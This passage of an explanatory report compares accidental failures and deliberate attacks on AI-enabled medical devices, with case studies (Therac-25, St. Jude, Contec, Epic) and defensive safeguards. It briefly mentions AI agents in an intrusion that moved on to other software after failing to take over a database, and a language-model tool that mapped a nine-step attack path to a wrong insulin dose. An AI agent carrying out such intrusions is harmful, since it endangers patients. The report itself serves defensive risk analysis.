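The FDA gives the example of a software fault that appears only occasionally in normal use. A manufacturer might reasonably accept that risk. But an attacker could seek out such a fault and trigger it continuously, which could make the risk unacceptable.

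The Therac-25 shows how much an adversary can change the estimate of risk. The center in Tyler treated more than 500 patients before the race condition caused an overdose there. But someone who knew the right keystrokes and had access to the console could have triggered the race condition almost every time.

Attack rates are also hard to estimate because there are few past attacks to count, outsiders cannot easily judge an attacker's intentions, and future attacks may not resemble earlier ones, as *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* points out. For example, attack rates from 2020 reflect a time before AI made flaws much easier to find.

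Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the estimate can also influence the attacker. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking may avoid the top two because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose the attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, which would make almost any ranking come true.

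Keeping the ranking secret does not fully solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A would succeed 30% of the time and attack B 60% of the time, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on B, which would cut the deaths from B to 100,000, or divide the budget between the two, which would cut the deaths from either attack to 200,000. The table shows how many lives each choice saves on average.

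| | Attacker cannot test B in advance | Attacker can test B in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Divide the budget | 480,000 | 576,000 |

If the attacker cannot test B, they will choose it because it has the better odds, so the defender should concentrate on B. An attacker who can test B will find 40% of the time that it would fail and will switch to A, which a defense of B does not stop. The defender's best choice therefore depends on what the attacker can find out. Similarly, a device maker that protects only the weakest connection to its insulin app may be unprepared for an intruder who tests that connection, finds it secure and turns to the cloud account.

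Not everyone accepts this criticism. Rios and Rios Insua note that Ezell and colleagues defended the use of conventional probability methods for terrorism. In a passage quoted by Brown and Cox, Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability, whether of an attack or a natural hazard, depends on what the analyst currently knows. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that the attacker may know something different. Brown and Cox don't rule out modeling an attacker, but they say analysts must include what the attacker might learn.

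Past frequency also predicts some attacks better than others. Criminals claim hundreds of ransomware attacks on health care providers every year, so a hospital can roughly estimate its own risk. Nobody has a comparable count of attacks that tamper with a patient's glucose readings.

### Two sensors and one gateway

Engineers often add a second sensor so that a mistake by one does not go unnoticed. If two glucose sensors are each wrong once in 1,000 readings, for unrelated reasons, both are wrong at the same time only once in a million:

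1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that both sensors send their readings through the same gateway, a small relay that passes data on to the app. An intruder who controls the gateway can falsify both readings. If c is the chance that an intruder is doing so when a reading arrives,

chance that both readings are wrong ≈ c + 1/1,000,000

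If c is 1 in 10,000, the result is 101 in a million, about 100 times the original estimate. A third sensor behind the same gateway would hardly help, because it would reduce only the smaller term.

An intruder can make false readings agree. Two glucose sensors that fail independently will usually show different values, such as 250 and 60 mg/dL, so the app can detect a problem by comparing them. If an intruder sends 250 and 248, the same comparison makes the false readings look more reliable.

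Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together. It can happen by accident. A programming mistake in the gateway could corrupt both readings, and the CrowdStrike outage stopped computers in hundreds of hospitals. But the FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or resend messages. Under that assumption, two unprotected readings sent over the same network are not independent evidence. A finger-prick reading that the patient types into the phone would be better, since it does not pass through the gateway.

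### The same average, a different emergency

Suppose that 10,000 patients each use a device with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, one device fails per day whether the failures are independent or all happen together, but the manufacturer and hospitals have to prepare very differently for the two cases.

| | Independent failures | All devices fail together |
|---|---|---|
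| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.99% |
| Days with more than five failures | About two every ten years | One every 27 years |
| Failures on such a day | Usually six or seven | 10,000 |

A manufacturer with a dozen spare devices could handle almost any day in the middle column, but no reasonable stock of spares would be enough for the day in the last column.

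The average number of injuries can differ too, because patients are less likely to get help when everyone needs it at once. If one failure in 100 causes an injury when staff can respond, independent failures cause an injury about every 100 days. If the figure rises to one in ten when all the devices fail together, 1,000 injuries occur on a single day, which averages one every ten days over 27 years. In ISO 14971 terms, P1 is the same, but P2 is ten times as high.

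The FDA describes a similar case, in which all the bedside monitors on a network restart at the same time and there are too few staff to watch every patient. It recommends that manufacturers of connected devices describe how they would defend against attacks that could harm many patients at once.

Failures that happen together are also hard to learn from. If devices fail independently, the manufacturer has at least one new failure to investigate on about 63% of days. If all the devices fail together, there is a 69% chance that ten years will pass without a failure, so a perfect record is only weak evidence of safety. An attacker could also choose the day, such as a holiday when few technicians are working.

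### Adapting to fixes and hiding

Unlike a worn-out sensor, an attacker may respond to a fix by trying something else. When the AI agents in the MONAI Label intrusion failed to take over a database, they moved on to other software.

According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, follow-up studies found that 18 proposed defenses of learned models against adversarial examples were weaker than originally reported. Testing a defense against known attacks therefore tends to overstate how well it will work, because future attackers can design new attacks to get around that defense.

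An attacker's ability to adapt can also help the defender. Brown and Cox point out that credible information about countermeasures may persuade an attacker not to try, whereas deterrence has no effect on random failures.

Elnawawy and colleagues note that an intruder who injects glucose readings has to keep them physiologically plausible, or the system may reject them. If the app rejects readings above 400 mg/dL, the intruder can deliberately send 390, whereas a faulty sensor would produce a reading just under the limit only by chance.

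Other attackers have little reason to hide. Ransomware groups announce themselves because they want payment. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* found no compelling example of a realistic attack in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. Concealment could help an attacker deny responsibility or continue the attack for longer, but it was rarely essential. Accidental errors can also stay hidden for a long time, as drift often does.

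### Which differences depend on intent

Accidents differ most clearly from attacks when the accidents come from parts wearing out. Software defects also cause accidents, but they share two of the features in the table's last column. A defect is in every copy of a program, so failures are not independent, and their frequency is usually unknown before they cause trouble. AECL's figure of one in 100 billion for the Therac-25 was no more reliable than a guess about an attacker would have been.

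Only three of the differences depend on intent: searching for inputs that cause a failure, adapting to fixes, and hiding the cause. The students in Chicago who tripped the Therac-20's breakers came close to searching, since they tried edits that experienced operators would not have made. But they were not looking for a failure and had no reason to repeat the edits that caused one.

Attackers also often use faults that could cause harm even without an attack. Chase and colleagues note that AI systems are mostly ordinary software, with the same coding errors and design flaws, which attackers can exploit. For example, an intruder could exploit the missing check for duplicate glucose readings by recording a message and sending it again.

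A fix for the accident may only partly stop the attack. Giving each reading a unique number lets the app discard accidental duplicates, but an intruder who can edit messages could change the number. To prevent that, the sensor would have to add a cryptographic signature, a code that the app can check but an intruder cannot produce without a secret key.

### Analyzing accidents and attacks together

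Because accidents and attacks can lead to the same hazardous situation, some engineers recommend analyzing them together. The *STPA Handbook* describes the traditional approach as dividing a system into components and examining each one in isolation. This can miss accidents in which every component works as designed, such as one caused by an insulin recommendation based on an accurate reading that arrived half an hour late.

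Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Leveson developed after studying accidents such as those with the Therac-25, instead treats safety as a problem of control. A controller gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. To choose the right command, it needs an accurate model of the process. In the insulin app, the process is the patient's blood glucose, the commands are dose recommendations, and the feedback is the sensor readings. The app's model includes its latest glucose estimate and its record of recent injections. If either is wrong, the app can recommend a dangerous dose even though no part has broken.

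System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this idea to look for hazards before an accident happens. For the insulin app, the analysis could proceed as follows:

1. Define the loss to prevent, such as severe injury from low blood glucose, and the hazards that could lead to it.
2. Draw the control loop, including the sensor, network, model, screen and patient.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or continued for too long.
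4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, adds deliberate acts to the last step. The table shows both methods applied to the app, with high glucose as a second hazard.

| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends insulin when glucose is low | Sugar on the patient's finger raises the meter reading | An intruder sends a false high reading |
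| Recommends nothing when glucose is very high | The phone loses its connection | An intruder blocks the readings |
| Recommends a dose too late | An overloaded server responds slowly | An intruder delays the messages |
| Keeps recommending corrections after one is enough | The app fails to save an injection | An intruder deletes the record |

The engineers can then write safety rules that apply whatever the cause. For example, the app should not recommend a correction unless it has a recent reading and a complete record of injections. If a record is missing, the app should stop and ask the patient, whether the cause is a bug or an intruder. *SAFE and Secure* describes a related method, which separates the immediate effect of an error from its cause so that one analysis can cover both faults and attacks.

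Drawing the whole loop can also show who is in control. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including an insulin system that doses patients automatically and a model that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies. The sepsis model was meant to support doctors' decisions, but if a hospital required doctors to follow its warnings, the model would in effect be the controller. The same is true of the insulin system if the patient accepts every dose without checking. The study also added a category of causes that conventional STPA usually leaves out, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system does before its safeguards are adjusted to match.

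Mitra and colleagues applied STPA-Sec to d-Nav, with low blood glucose as the hazard and excess insulin as the unsafe action. Their tool used a language model to work out how an intruder might exploit a vulnerable home Wi-Fi router, and it produced a nine-step path from the router to a wrong dose. The tool does not account for existing safeguards, so an engineer has to remove the attacks that those safeguards would stop. Most of the earlier STPA tools that Mitra and colleagues examined considered only accidental failures, and the others relied on users to know about the vulnerabilities.

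Past accidents can also inform a security analysis. Members of the same team analyzed more than 10,000 adverse event reports about surgical robots to identify common causes and missing safeguards. An attacker who can reproduce a sequence of errors that injured a patient by accident may be able to cause the same injury deliberately. These case studies show that the methods can uncover plausible dangers, but not that devices designed using them injure fewer people.

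### Reasons to keep the analyses separate

The FDA recommends separate but connected safety and security assessments, partly because they require different evidence. A safety engineer can estimate P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, from test results, complaints and the failure rates of similar parts. A security engineer has to consider known vulnerabilities, attempts to break into the device, and what an attacker would gain. Combining all this evidence into one probability could make a guess about attackers look as reliable as a measured failure rate.

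The same device can have very different levels of accident and adversarial risk. The FDA notes that a product with a serious software risk may have a small security risk because of its design, or the other way around. An unconnected thermometer needs few security measures, but the same thermometer needs many more if it supplies readings to a system that controls treatment automatically.

Assessing the two kinds of risk also requires different expertise. Judging whether a sepsis model has drifted takes statistics and clinical knowledge, while judging whether an intruder could alter its inputs takes experience with networks and software attacks. Few people have both, and a single team may neglect the risk it understands less well.

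An adversary can also shorten the time available to gather evidence. A hospital may need a year of outcomes to establish that a model is overestimating risk, and if it acts sooner, it could end up recalibrating the model because of chance variation. Once someone publishes a working exploit, waiting a year for evidence of harm would be reckless. The FDA warns that a vulnerability is likely to become easier to exploit as a device ages, whereas a known programming mistake does not become easier to trigger with age unless people start using the device differently.

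Separate safety and security teams can undermine each other's work. A security engineer might make an infusion pump lock after three wrong passwords to slow down an intruder, but the lock could also stop a nurse from changing the dose in an emergency. A safety engineer might help the nurse by adding an emergency override that anyone at the pump can use, including an intruder who gets into the room. Each change looks like an improvement to the team that made it, so someone has to check both against the same list of hazards before the pump reaches a patient.

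## Detecting wrong outputs, telling faults from attacks, and limiting harm

When the insulin app recommends a dangerous dose, the most urgent task is to stop the patient from taking it. The manufacturer then has to find out whether a fault or an intruder caused the error, because replacing a sensor will not keep an intruder out.

### Drift monitors

A drift monitor compares a model's recent data with data from a period when the model worked well. Some monitors look only at the inputs. A common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts patients into groups and compares each group's share of the total then and now:

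PSI = Σ (now_b − then_b) × ln(now_b ÷ then_b)

Suppose that 50% of the patients in the training data were under 60, 30% were 60 to 75, and 20% were older. At a clinic that uses the model, the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%:

PSI = (−0.2 × ln 0.6) + 0 + (0.2 × ln 2) ≈ 0.24

Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and a value above 0.25 as a large shift, so this clinic has good reason to check its model. But these thresholds are only conventions, and a high value does not show that the predictions have worsened.

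An input monitor works quickly because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes, but it misses concept drift. If a new drug makes a complication rarer and the clinic's patients stay the same, the PSI stays at zero. An input monitor can also point to the wrong cause. Many inputs to the VA's risk score shifted during the pandemic, but removing them did not reduce the drift.

An outcome monitor compares predictions with what happened to patients. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a month a 20% risk of sepsis, but their true risk has fallen to 14%. The hospital expects 20 cases in a month and sees about 14. Chance alone can easily produce a number that low among 100 patients, so one month is weak evidence that the model is wrong. After six months, the hospital expects 120 cases and sees about 84. Chance would produce a number that low less than once in 1,000 times, so the monitor can detect the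 error, but only after half a year.

Both kinds of monitor rely on totals, so they can miss errors in a small group of patients. An intruder who falsifies one person's glucose readings will not noticeably change the averages for 10,000 users. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that a hospital that tracks only how well a model ranks patients may overlook longer delays, extra work for staff, and problems that began with a particular software version.

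### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check examines one input or output at a time. The insulin app could reject readings that are outside the sensor's range, have an old timestamp, or change faster than a person's glucose can.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 90 mg/dL and an intruder sends a reading of 250 five minutes after a genuine one. That is a rise of 32 mg/dL per minute, and glucose rarely changes by more than a few mg/dL per minute, so the app can reject the reading. But if the app allows a rise of 3 mg/dL per minute, an intruder who stays at that limit can raise the reported glucose from 90 to 250 in about 53 minutes without triggering the check. A sensor that always reads 20 mg/dL too high will also pass the check, because its readings rise and fall at a normal rate.

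Stricter limits catch more errors but reject more genuine readings. Discarding a true reading of 45 mg/dL because glucose fell unusually fast would be dangerous. The app would be safer if it instead withheld any insulin recommendation, warned the patient and asked for a finger-prick test.

Image models need a different check because no single pixel is implausible. Some systems measure how much a scan differs from the training images and decline to answer if the difference is too large. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that developers define in advance when a model should abstain. The check can catch a blurred scan or a child's scan sent to a model for adults. It can miss a scan from the wrong patient if it resembles the training images, or a scan in which an intruder has inserted a realistic tumor.

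### Attack detectors

Some attack detectors look for patterns from earlier attacks, such as a known piece of malicious code. They produce few false alarms but miss new methods. Others learn normal activity and report departures from it. This approach suits medical devices, which *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026) describes as odd but predictable. An office computer contacts thousands of addresses, but a bedside monitor may contact only one or two, so an unfamiliar address stands out.

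Neither method works well against an intruder who uses a stolen password to do things the real user often does. A network detector also cannot pick up interference that happens before the data reach the network, such as tampering with the sensor.

Developers of language models can add guardrails, which check for unexpected or malicious inputs and outputs. Chase and colleagues caution that these are new and offer no solid guarantees. Many existing attacks on language models target systems with such restrictions.

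### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate attack detector will usually be wrong when it raises an alarm, because attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious inputs but raises a false alarm on 1% of genuine ones. In the earlier example, 10,000 people used the insulin app and each received about 1,000 recommendations a year, which makes about 10 million inputs a year.

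| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Genuine | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,098 |

The share of alarms that are right is

99 ÷ 100,098 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. The manufacturer would get 274 alarms a day. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, that is about 46 hours of work every day, nearly all of it spent on genuine readings. Analysts in that position will probably start to dismiss alarms, including the right ones.

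Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the manufacturer would need to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.001%. It could raise an alarm only when a second detector agrees with the first. If the two were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and 98 correct ones, so one alarm in 11 would be correct. But an attacker who knows how both detectors work may be able to evade both.

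A detector with so many false alarms can still protect patients if the response to each alarm causes little inconvenience. A 1% false alarm rate means about ten false alarms per user per year. Asking for a finger-prick test each time is a small burden, while locking the app would be much worse. The test would also expose most of the dangerous readings, whether they came from an intruder or a bad sensor.

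The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on other evidence. If someone is known to have broken into an account, the manufacturer might estimate that perhaps one in 100 inputs from that account is malicious. Half of the same detector's alarms on that account would then be correct. Analysts can therefore concentrate on accounts with other warning signs, such as a login from an unfamiliar country.

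### Records an investigator needs

After a wrong dose appears, investigators can trace its cause only if the device kept the right records.

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Readings stored on the sensor | Whether the app received what the sensor measured |
| The model's exact input and output, with times | Whether investigators can reproduce the dose |
| Software and model version, with a code calculated from the files | Whether the program matches the one the manufacturer released |
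| Logins and changes to settings | Who changed the correction factor or dose limit, and when |
| Network connections | Whether the phone or server contacted an unexpected address |
| What the screen showed and what the patient did | Whether the error reached the patient |

Suppose the app recommended 3.75 units to a patient whose glucose was 90 mg/dL. Investigators could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the sensor's stored reading with the one the app received. If the sensor stored 90 and the app received 250, something changed the reading on the way.
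2. If both show 250, test the sensor on a bench and look for damage or tampering.
3. If both show 90, run the saved input and settings through a clean copy of the same software version. If the copy also recommends 3.75 units, the cause lies in the released model or the saved settings. If it recommends nothing, the installed program probably differs from the released one.

These steps locate the error but do not show whether someone caused it deliberately, because a programming mistake can also change a reading in transit. Login and network records may show which it was, and so may the pattern of cases. A programming mistake often affects many people with the same software version, while an attack on one person may affect only that person's account.

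The third step is harder with some learned models. Chase and colleagues explain that programmers can usually rerun ordinary software with the same inputs and follow it step by step until the error appears. A learned model may give a different answer on each run, and nobody can trace its reasoning in the same way. If the device did not save the original output, investigators may be unable to reproduce it.

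Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a standard list of details to include in reports of AI-related incidents: the product version, the state of the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response, any affected subgroup and, where possible, a count of uses. These details would fill many gaps in today's adverse event reports. The list is better suited to accidents than to attacks because it omits logins and network connections.

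An intruder who controls a device may also be able to edit its records. It helps to copy each entry to a separate computer that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Small devices may lack the memory or power to keep detailed records themselves.

### Error messages on St. Jude heart devices

In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters and the security company MedSec alleged that hackers could crash St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and other implanted heart devices. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, so it stood to profit from the allegations. Its evidence included a screenshot of error messages that appeared after a simulated attack.

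Researchers who repeated the experiments came to "strikingly different conclusions", according to the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016). The team, which included a cardiologist, produced the same error messages without an attack. Crotti (2016), in *St. Jude Medical May Not Have a Cybersecurity Problem After All*, reports that the messages appear when the device isn't plugged in. The device is designed to receive electrical signals from the heart, so it reports a problem when it lies on a bench with nothing attached. *Study on St. Jude medical device security deemed “inconclusive”* (2016) adds that pacing and sensing still worked normally.

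The original experiment had no control, a test of the same device in the same setup without the attack. Without one, nobody could tell whether the attack or the setup had caused the messages. The Michigan researcher Kevin Fu told IEEE Spectrum that the team was saying the evidence for the allegations was weak, not that the allegations were false.

That caution was wise, because in fall 2016 another team independently confirmed some of the alleged flaws, according to *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, whose author was on the team. The FDA later announced recalls, including the 2017 recall of 465,000 pacemakers. The screenshot was still poor evidence, because finding a real weakness later does not make an ordinary error message proof of an attack. The case began as a disputed laboratory demonstration and ended with a known vulnerability, but no confirmed attack on a patient.

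### The death in Düsseldorf

The 2020 death in Germany raised a different problem, since nobody doubted that an attack had taken place. Ransomware crippled the Düsseldorf University Clinic, so an ambulance took a woman who needed life-saving treatment to a hospital in Wuppertal, where she died shortly after arriving. The German broadcaster DW reported that the state justice ministry suggested the delay had caused her death, and that the authorities had opened a negligent homicide investigation. It also reported that the attackers may not have meant to hit the hospital.

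Investigators concluded after two months that the woman was so ill that she "likely would have died anyway", according to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center.

Investigators could use computer records to establish when the ransomware stopped the hospital's systems, but they needed ambulance times and medical evidence about the patient's condition to judge what would have happened to her without the delay. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients in her condition would die even with prompt treatment, and that a delay raises the number to 95. The delay then causes five of the 95 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one of them is only about 5%.

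This also explains why large studies can show that ransomware kills patients even when prosecutors cannot prove it in any individual case. McGlave and colleagues estimated the extra deaths across many hospitals without identifying which patients would otherwise have lived.

### The Contec patient monitor

Investigators broadly agreed on what the Contec CMS8000's software could do but disagreed about why it could do it. The device is a conventional monitor that displays heart rate, blood oxygen and other vital signs. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FDA warned that it contained a backdoor, a hidden function that lets outsiders bypass security.

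CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes code that connects a patient monitor to a fixed internet address, copies whatever files it finds there, and overwrites the monitor's own files. The address belonged to a university, not the manufacturer. CISA thought this was very unlikely to be a normal way of updating the software. The code did not check that the files were genuine, track their versions, or record which files it had replaced. In a test with an invented patient, the monitor also sent patient data to the address as soon as it started up.

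The security company Claroty bought a monitor and reached a different conclusion. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* gives two main reasons for considering an insecure design more likely:

- Contec's manuals print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. If a hospital does so, the data stay inside its network. If it doesn't, the monitor looks for the address on the public internet.
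- Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was switching on, so a remote attacker would need someone at the bedside.

Claroty's explanation seems more convincing, since a company that wanted a secret channel would have little reason to publish the channel's address. The manuals do not explain why the checks are missing, though carelessness could be the reason. Neither investigation found direct evidence of what the programmers intended, and Claroty says new intelligence could change its view.

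The disagreement affects what a hospital should do first. If the function is a deliberate backdoor, the hospital has to consider that an intruder may already be in its network. If it is a design mistake, blocking the address is more urgent than looking for an intruder. Either way, an attacker could use the weakness to display false vital signs or disable the monitor, as Claroty demonstrated in 2022.

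The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) says the agency knew of no incidents or injuries. CISA saw the monitor try to reach the university's address but saw no reply. This is some reassurance, but the monitor kept no record of overwritten files, so a hospital might not have been able to tell if someone had altered it. The FDA advised staff to look for differences between the displayed vital signs and the patient's actual condition, a check that does not depend on the monitor's records.

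### Epic's missing audit trail

Hospitals usually keep an audit trail, a record of who opened which patient's file and when. In September 2026, Epic revealed that some configurations of MyChart, its software for accessing medical records, could let someone view records without leaving an entry in the audit trail. Epic had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to search its own software for weaknesses (PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*).

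Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026) notes that Epic did not report anyone using the flaw. It is therefore known only as a vulnerability. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said the company had paused hundreds of projects to work on repairs, but a spokesperson said a day later that its development schedule had not changed since August.

It is also unclear whether an intruder could have changed records as well as read them. *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) quotes a journalist's example of a hacker who deletes penicillin allergies from thousands of files without leaving a trace. An AI-enabled device that reads those files would treat the patients as having no penicillin allergy, and an investigator might blame a careless clerk or a software fault.

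An incomplete audit trail weakens any conclusion that rests on the absence of an entry. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that an intruder opened a file, and then finds nothing in the audit trail. If the trail records 99% of intrusions, the chance falls to about 0.2%:

(0.20 × 0.01) ÷ (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80) ≈ 0.002

If it records 30% of them, the chance falls only to about 15%. The investigator would then need other evidence, such as a backup copy of the file or the pharmacy's own list of allergies.

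### Safeguards sorted by what they stop

Manufacturers can sometimes prevent an injury without knowing what caused the error. Some safeguards help against both accidents and attacks, while others help mainly against one.

| Safeguard | Mainly against | What it does for the insulin app | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | Both | Blocks 12 units if the limit is 6 | A wrong dose of 3.75 units |
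| Independent alarm | Both | Wakes the patient when glucose falls | An error that also affects the alarm |
| Safe fallback | Both | Replaces a doubtful dose with the physician's written table | An error that looks normal |
| Rollback | Both | Restores the last version after a bad update | A defect in the last version too |
| Recalibration | Accidents | Corrects a sensor that reads 20 mg/dL too high | False readings that keep changing |
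| Local validation | Accidents | Shows that the model does badly for a clinic's patients | A hidden trigger that the test data lack |
| Authentication | Attacks | Rejects readings from anything but the patient's sensor | A faulty sensor, or a stolen password |
| Signed updates | Attacks | Rejects software that the manufacturer did not release | The manufacturer's own mistakes |
| Network separation | Attacks | Keeps an infected office computer away from the app's servers | An attack through a connection the app needs |
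| Adversarial training | Attacks | Makes the model less sensitive to small, deliberate changes | False readings that look real |

A dose limit works best against large errors. A fixed limit cannot block a dose of 3.75 units of insulin, which could kill a patient whose blood glucose is 90 mg/dL, because the same dose is right for a patient at 250. The app could set a lower limit when it has no recent finger-prick reading. It also has to count earlier doses, or an intruder could prompt the patient to inject repeatedly while keeping each dose under the limit.

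The limit also needs protection from intruders. Zorz's interview with the security researcher Davy Preuveneers mentions that banks make customers wait before a higher transaction limit takes effect. The insulin app could similarly wait a day before applying any increase in the maximum dose, and notify the clinic.

**Independent alarms and fallbacks.** A glucose alarm is independent only if it has its own sensor and does not receive its data through the same phone as the app. As a fallback, the app can stop and show a written dosing table, but an automated pump that stops could leave a patient without insulin for hours. An attacker can trigger a fallback by blocking readings, so patients must be able to manage with it for as long as a repair takes. For devices that depend on the cloud, Chase and colleagues suggest storing enough data locally to keep the device working during an outage, and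 keeping backups in several places.

Rolling back to an earlier version is a quick remedy for a faulty update or a model that got worse after retraining. But the earlier version may contain security flaws that the update fixed, and an attacker might try to force a rollback to bring them back. Rollback will not help if someone poisoned data that both versions learned from.

Before using a model, a hospital can check for poor performance on its own patients by running the model on current patients without showing anyone the results. Recalibration can then correct some of the errors, but it should not happen automatically whenever a drift monitor raises an alarm. An intruder who controls the incoming data could trigger the alarm and steer the correction so that the model keeps giving wrong doses after the intruder has left.

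**Authentication and signed updates.** A signed update carries a cryptographic signature, like the one suggested earlier for glucose readings. The device checks the signature and refuses to install the update if it is invalid. The Contec monitor had no such check. A valid signature shows who released an update but not whether it works, so it would not have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty update. Chase and colleagues warn that a powerful enough quantum computer could break the signature methods many devices now use, letting attackers forge updates.

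The phone that runs the insulin app is itself a weak point. Preuveneers, who co-wrote a 2008 paper on using phones to support people with diabetes, would no longer treat the phone as a trusted device because it now runs dozens of other companies' apps. This is another reason for the sensor to sign each reading before sending it to the phone.

**Network separation** is easier in a hospital than at home. A hospital can let a monitor contact only one central computer, which would have contained the Contec weakness. The insulin app runs on a patient's own phone and Wi-Fi, and the manufacturer controls only its own servers. On those servers, it can apply what Chase and colleagues call least privilege, giving each part of the system only the access it needs. For example, the model has to read the record of injections but does not need permission to delete entries.

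In **adversarial training**, developers add deliberately altered inputs, labeled with the correct answers, to the training data. This can help an image model ignore tiny changes in pixels, but it helps the insulin app much less. If every reading, meal and dose the model receives is consistent with a glucose of 250, no amount of training will let it infer that the true value is 90.

Researchers have rarely tested whether these measures reduce injuries. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe their proposed controls as testable safeguards, not a validated safety standard.

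### The clinician as a safeguard

Many AI-enabled devices rely on a clinician to notice a wrong output. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues that tested this safeguard with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed patients from written cases. When the clinicians saw advice from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them image-based explanations of the model's output did not significantly reduce this drop.

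The fall in accuracy matters because manufacturers might otherwise count the clinician as an independent check. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a clinician working alone is wrong in 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. But if seeing the model's wrong answers raises the clinician's error rate in those cases to 60%, both will be wrong in 3%.

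The study used written cases, so it does not show how many patients such advice would harm. Clinicians who can examine a patient or order another test might recover from bad advice, but they may also have less time and more interruptions. The result is relevant to attacks as well as accidents, since a poisoned model could give the same kind of consistently wrong advice as a model trained on poor data.

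Repetition, as well as trust, affects how clinicians respond to alerts. Clinicians accept fewer alerts as repeated notifications increase, according to research that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, and doctors respond less to a colonoscopy system's prompts as a series of procedures goes on. A clinician can therefore err by following a wrong recommendation or by ignoring a right one. Filtering the alerts may help, but it can shift the work to whoever does the filtering.

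One possible remedy is to withhold some of the AI's recommendations so that clinicians have to make their own judgments. Before introducing a device, hospitals can also test how staff respond to deliberately wrong advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin stress that, besides being present, a clinician needs the knowledge to recognize an error, time to think about it, the authority to overrule the device, and a practical way to intervene.

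With the insulin app, the patient does most of this checking. A patient who sees only "3.75 units" has little information for judging whether the dose is right. The app could show the glucose reading and the previous dose next to the recommendation, or ask how the patient feels before recommending an unusually large dose. These checks might expose a false reading, but the question helps only if the patient doesn't get into the habit of tapping through it.

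### When safeguards conflict

Strict logins can lock out staff in an emergency, as in the earlier infusion pump example. For medical records, hospitals therefore often give clinicians "break-glass" access in an emergency. Preuveneers describes this as allowing access first and auditing it afterward. Ward computers may also stay logged in for a whole shift, which saves time but lets anyone who walks past use them.

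Break-glass access depends on a reliable audit trail. If a flaw like Epic's lets someone open a record without leaving an entry, no one can review that access. Making the login stricter for everyone could backfire, because people work around controls that get in their way. A nurse who has to type a long password 50 times a day may share an account with colleagues, and the audit trail will then show the wrong name.

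Designers can reduce the conflict between security and emergency access by setting different login requirements for different actions. An emergency doctor may have to read a patient's insulin history and pause an automated pump immediately, but rarely has to raise the maximum dose within seconds. Reading the history and pausing the pump could use break-glass access (an emergency override), while raising the maximum dose could require a full login. An intruder can still injure the patient by pausing the pump, though usually more slowly than with an overdose. An alarm that sounds whenever someone pauses the pump would give the patient time to react.

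Security repairs can also interrupt care. The computer scientist Rahul Gomes points out in Hook's article that hospitals, unlike banks, cannot shut down a system for an hour to update it. Contec's July 2025 patch removed all networking from the monitors. This closes the route for remote attacks, but staff can now see vital signs only at the bedside, so a nurse at a central station can no longer see when a patient is getting worse. A hospital that installs the patch therefore needs more staff near the patients, or different monitors.

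## How standards and regulators treat safety and security risk

Before a manufacturer can sell the insulin app, it has to document which risks it considered and why the remaining ones are acceptable. Manufacturers usually do this by following published standards. They assess accidents and attacks in two separate processes, which rate risk differently but have to exchange results.

### Safety risk: probability and severity

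Engineers follow ISO 14971 to manage safety risk. They list the hazards, estimate the probability (P1 × P2, as described earlier) and severity of harm, and compare the result with criteria the manufacturer set in advance. If the risk is too high, they change the design, add a protective measure or, as a last resort, warn users. They then check whether these measures created new risks.

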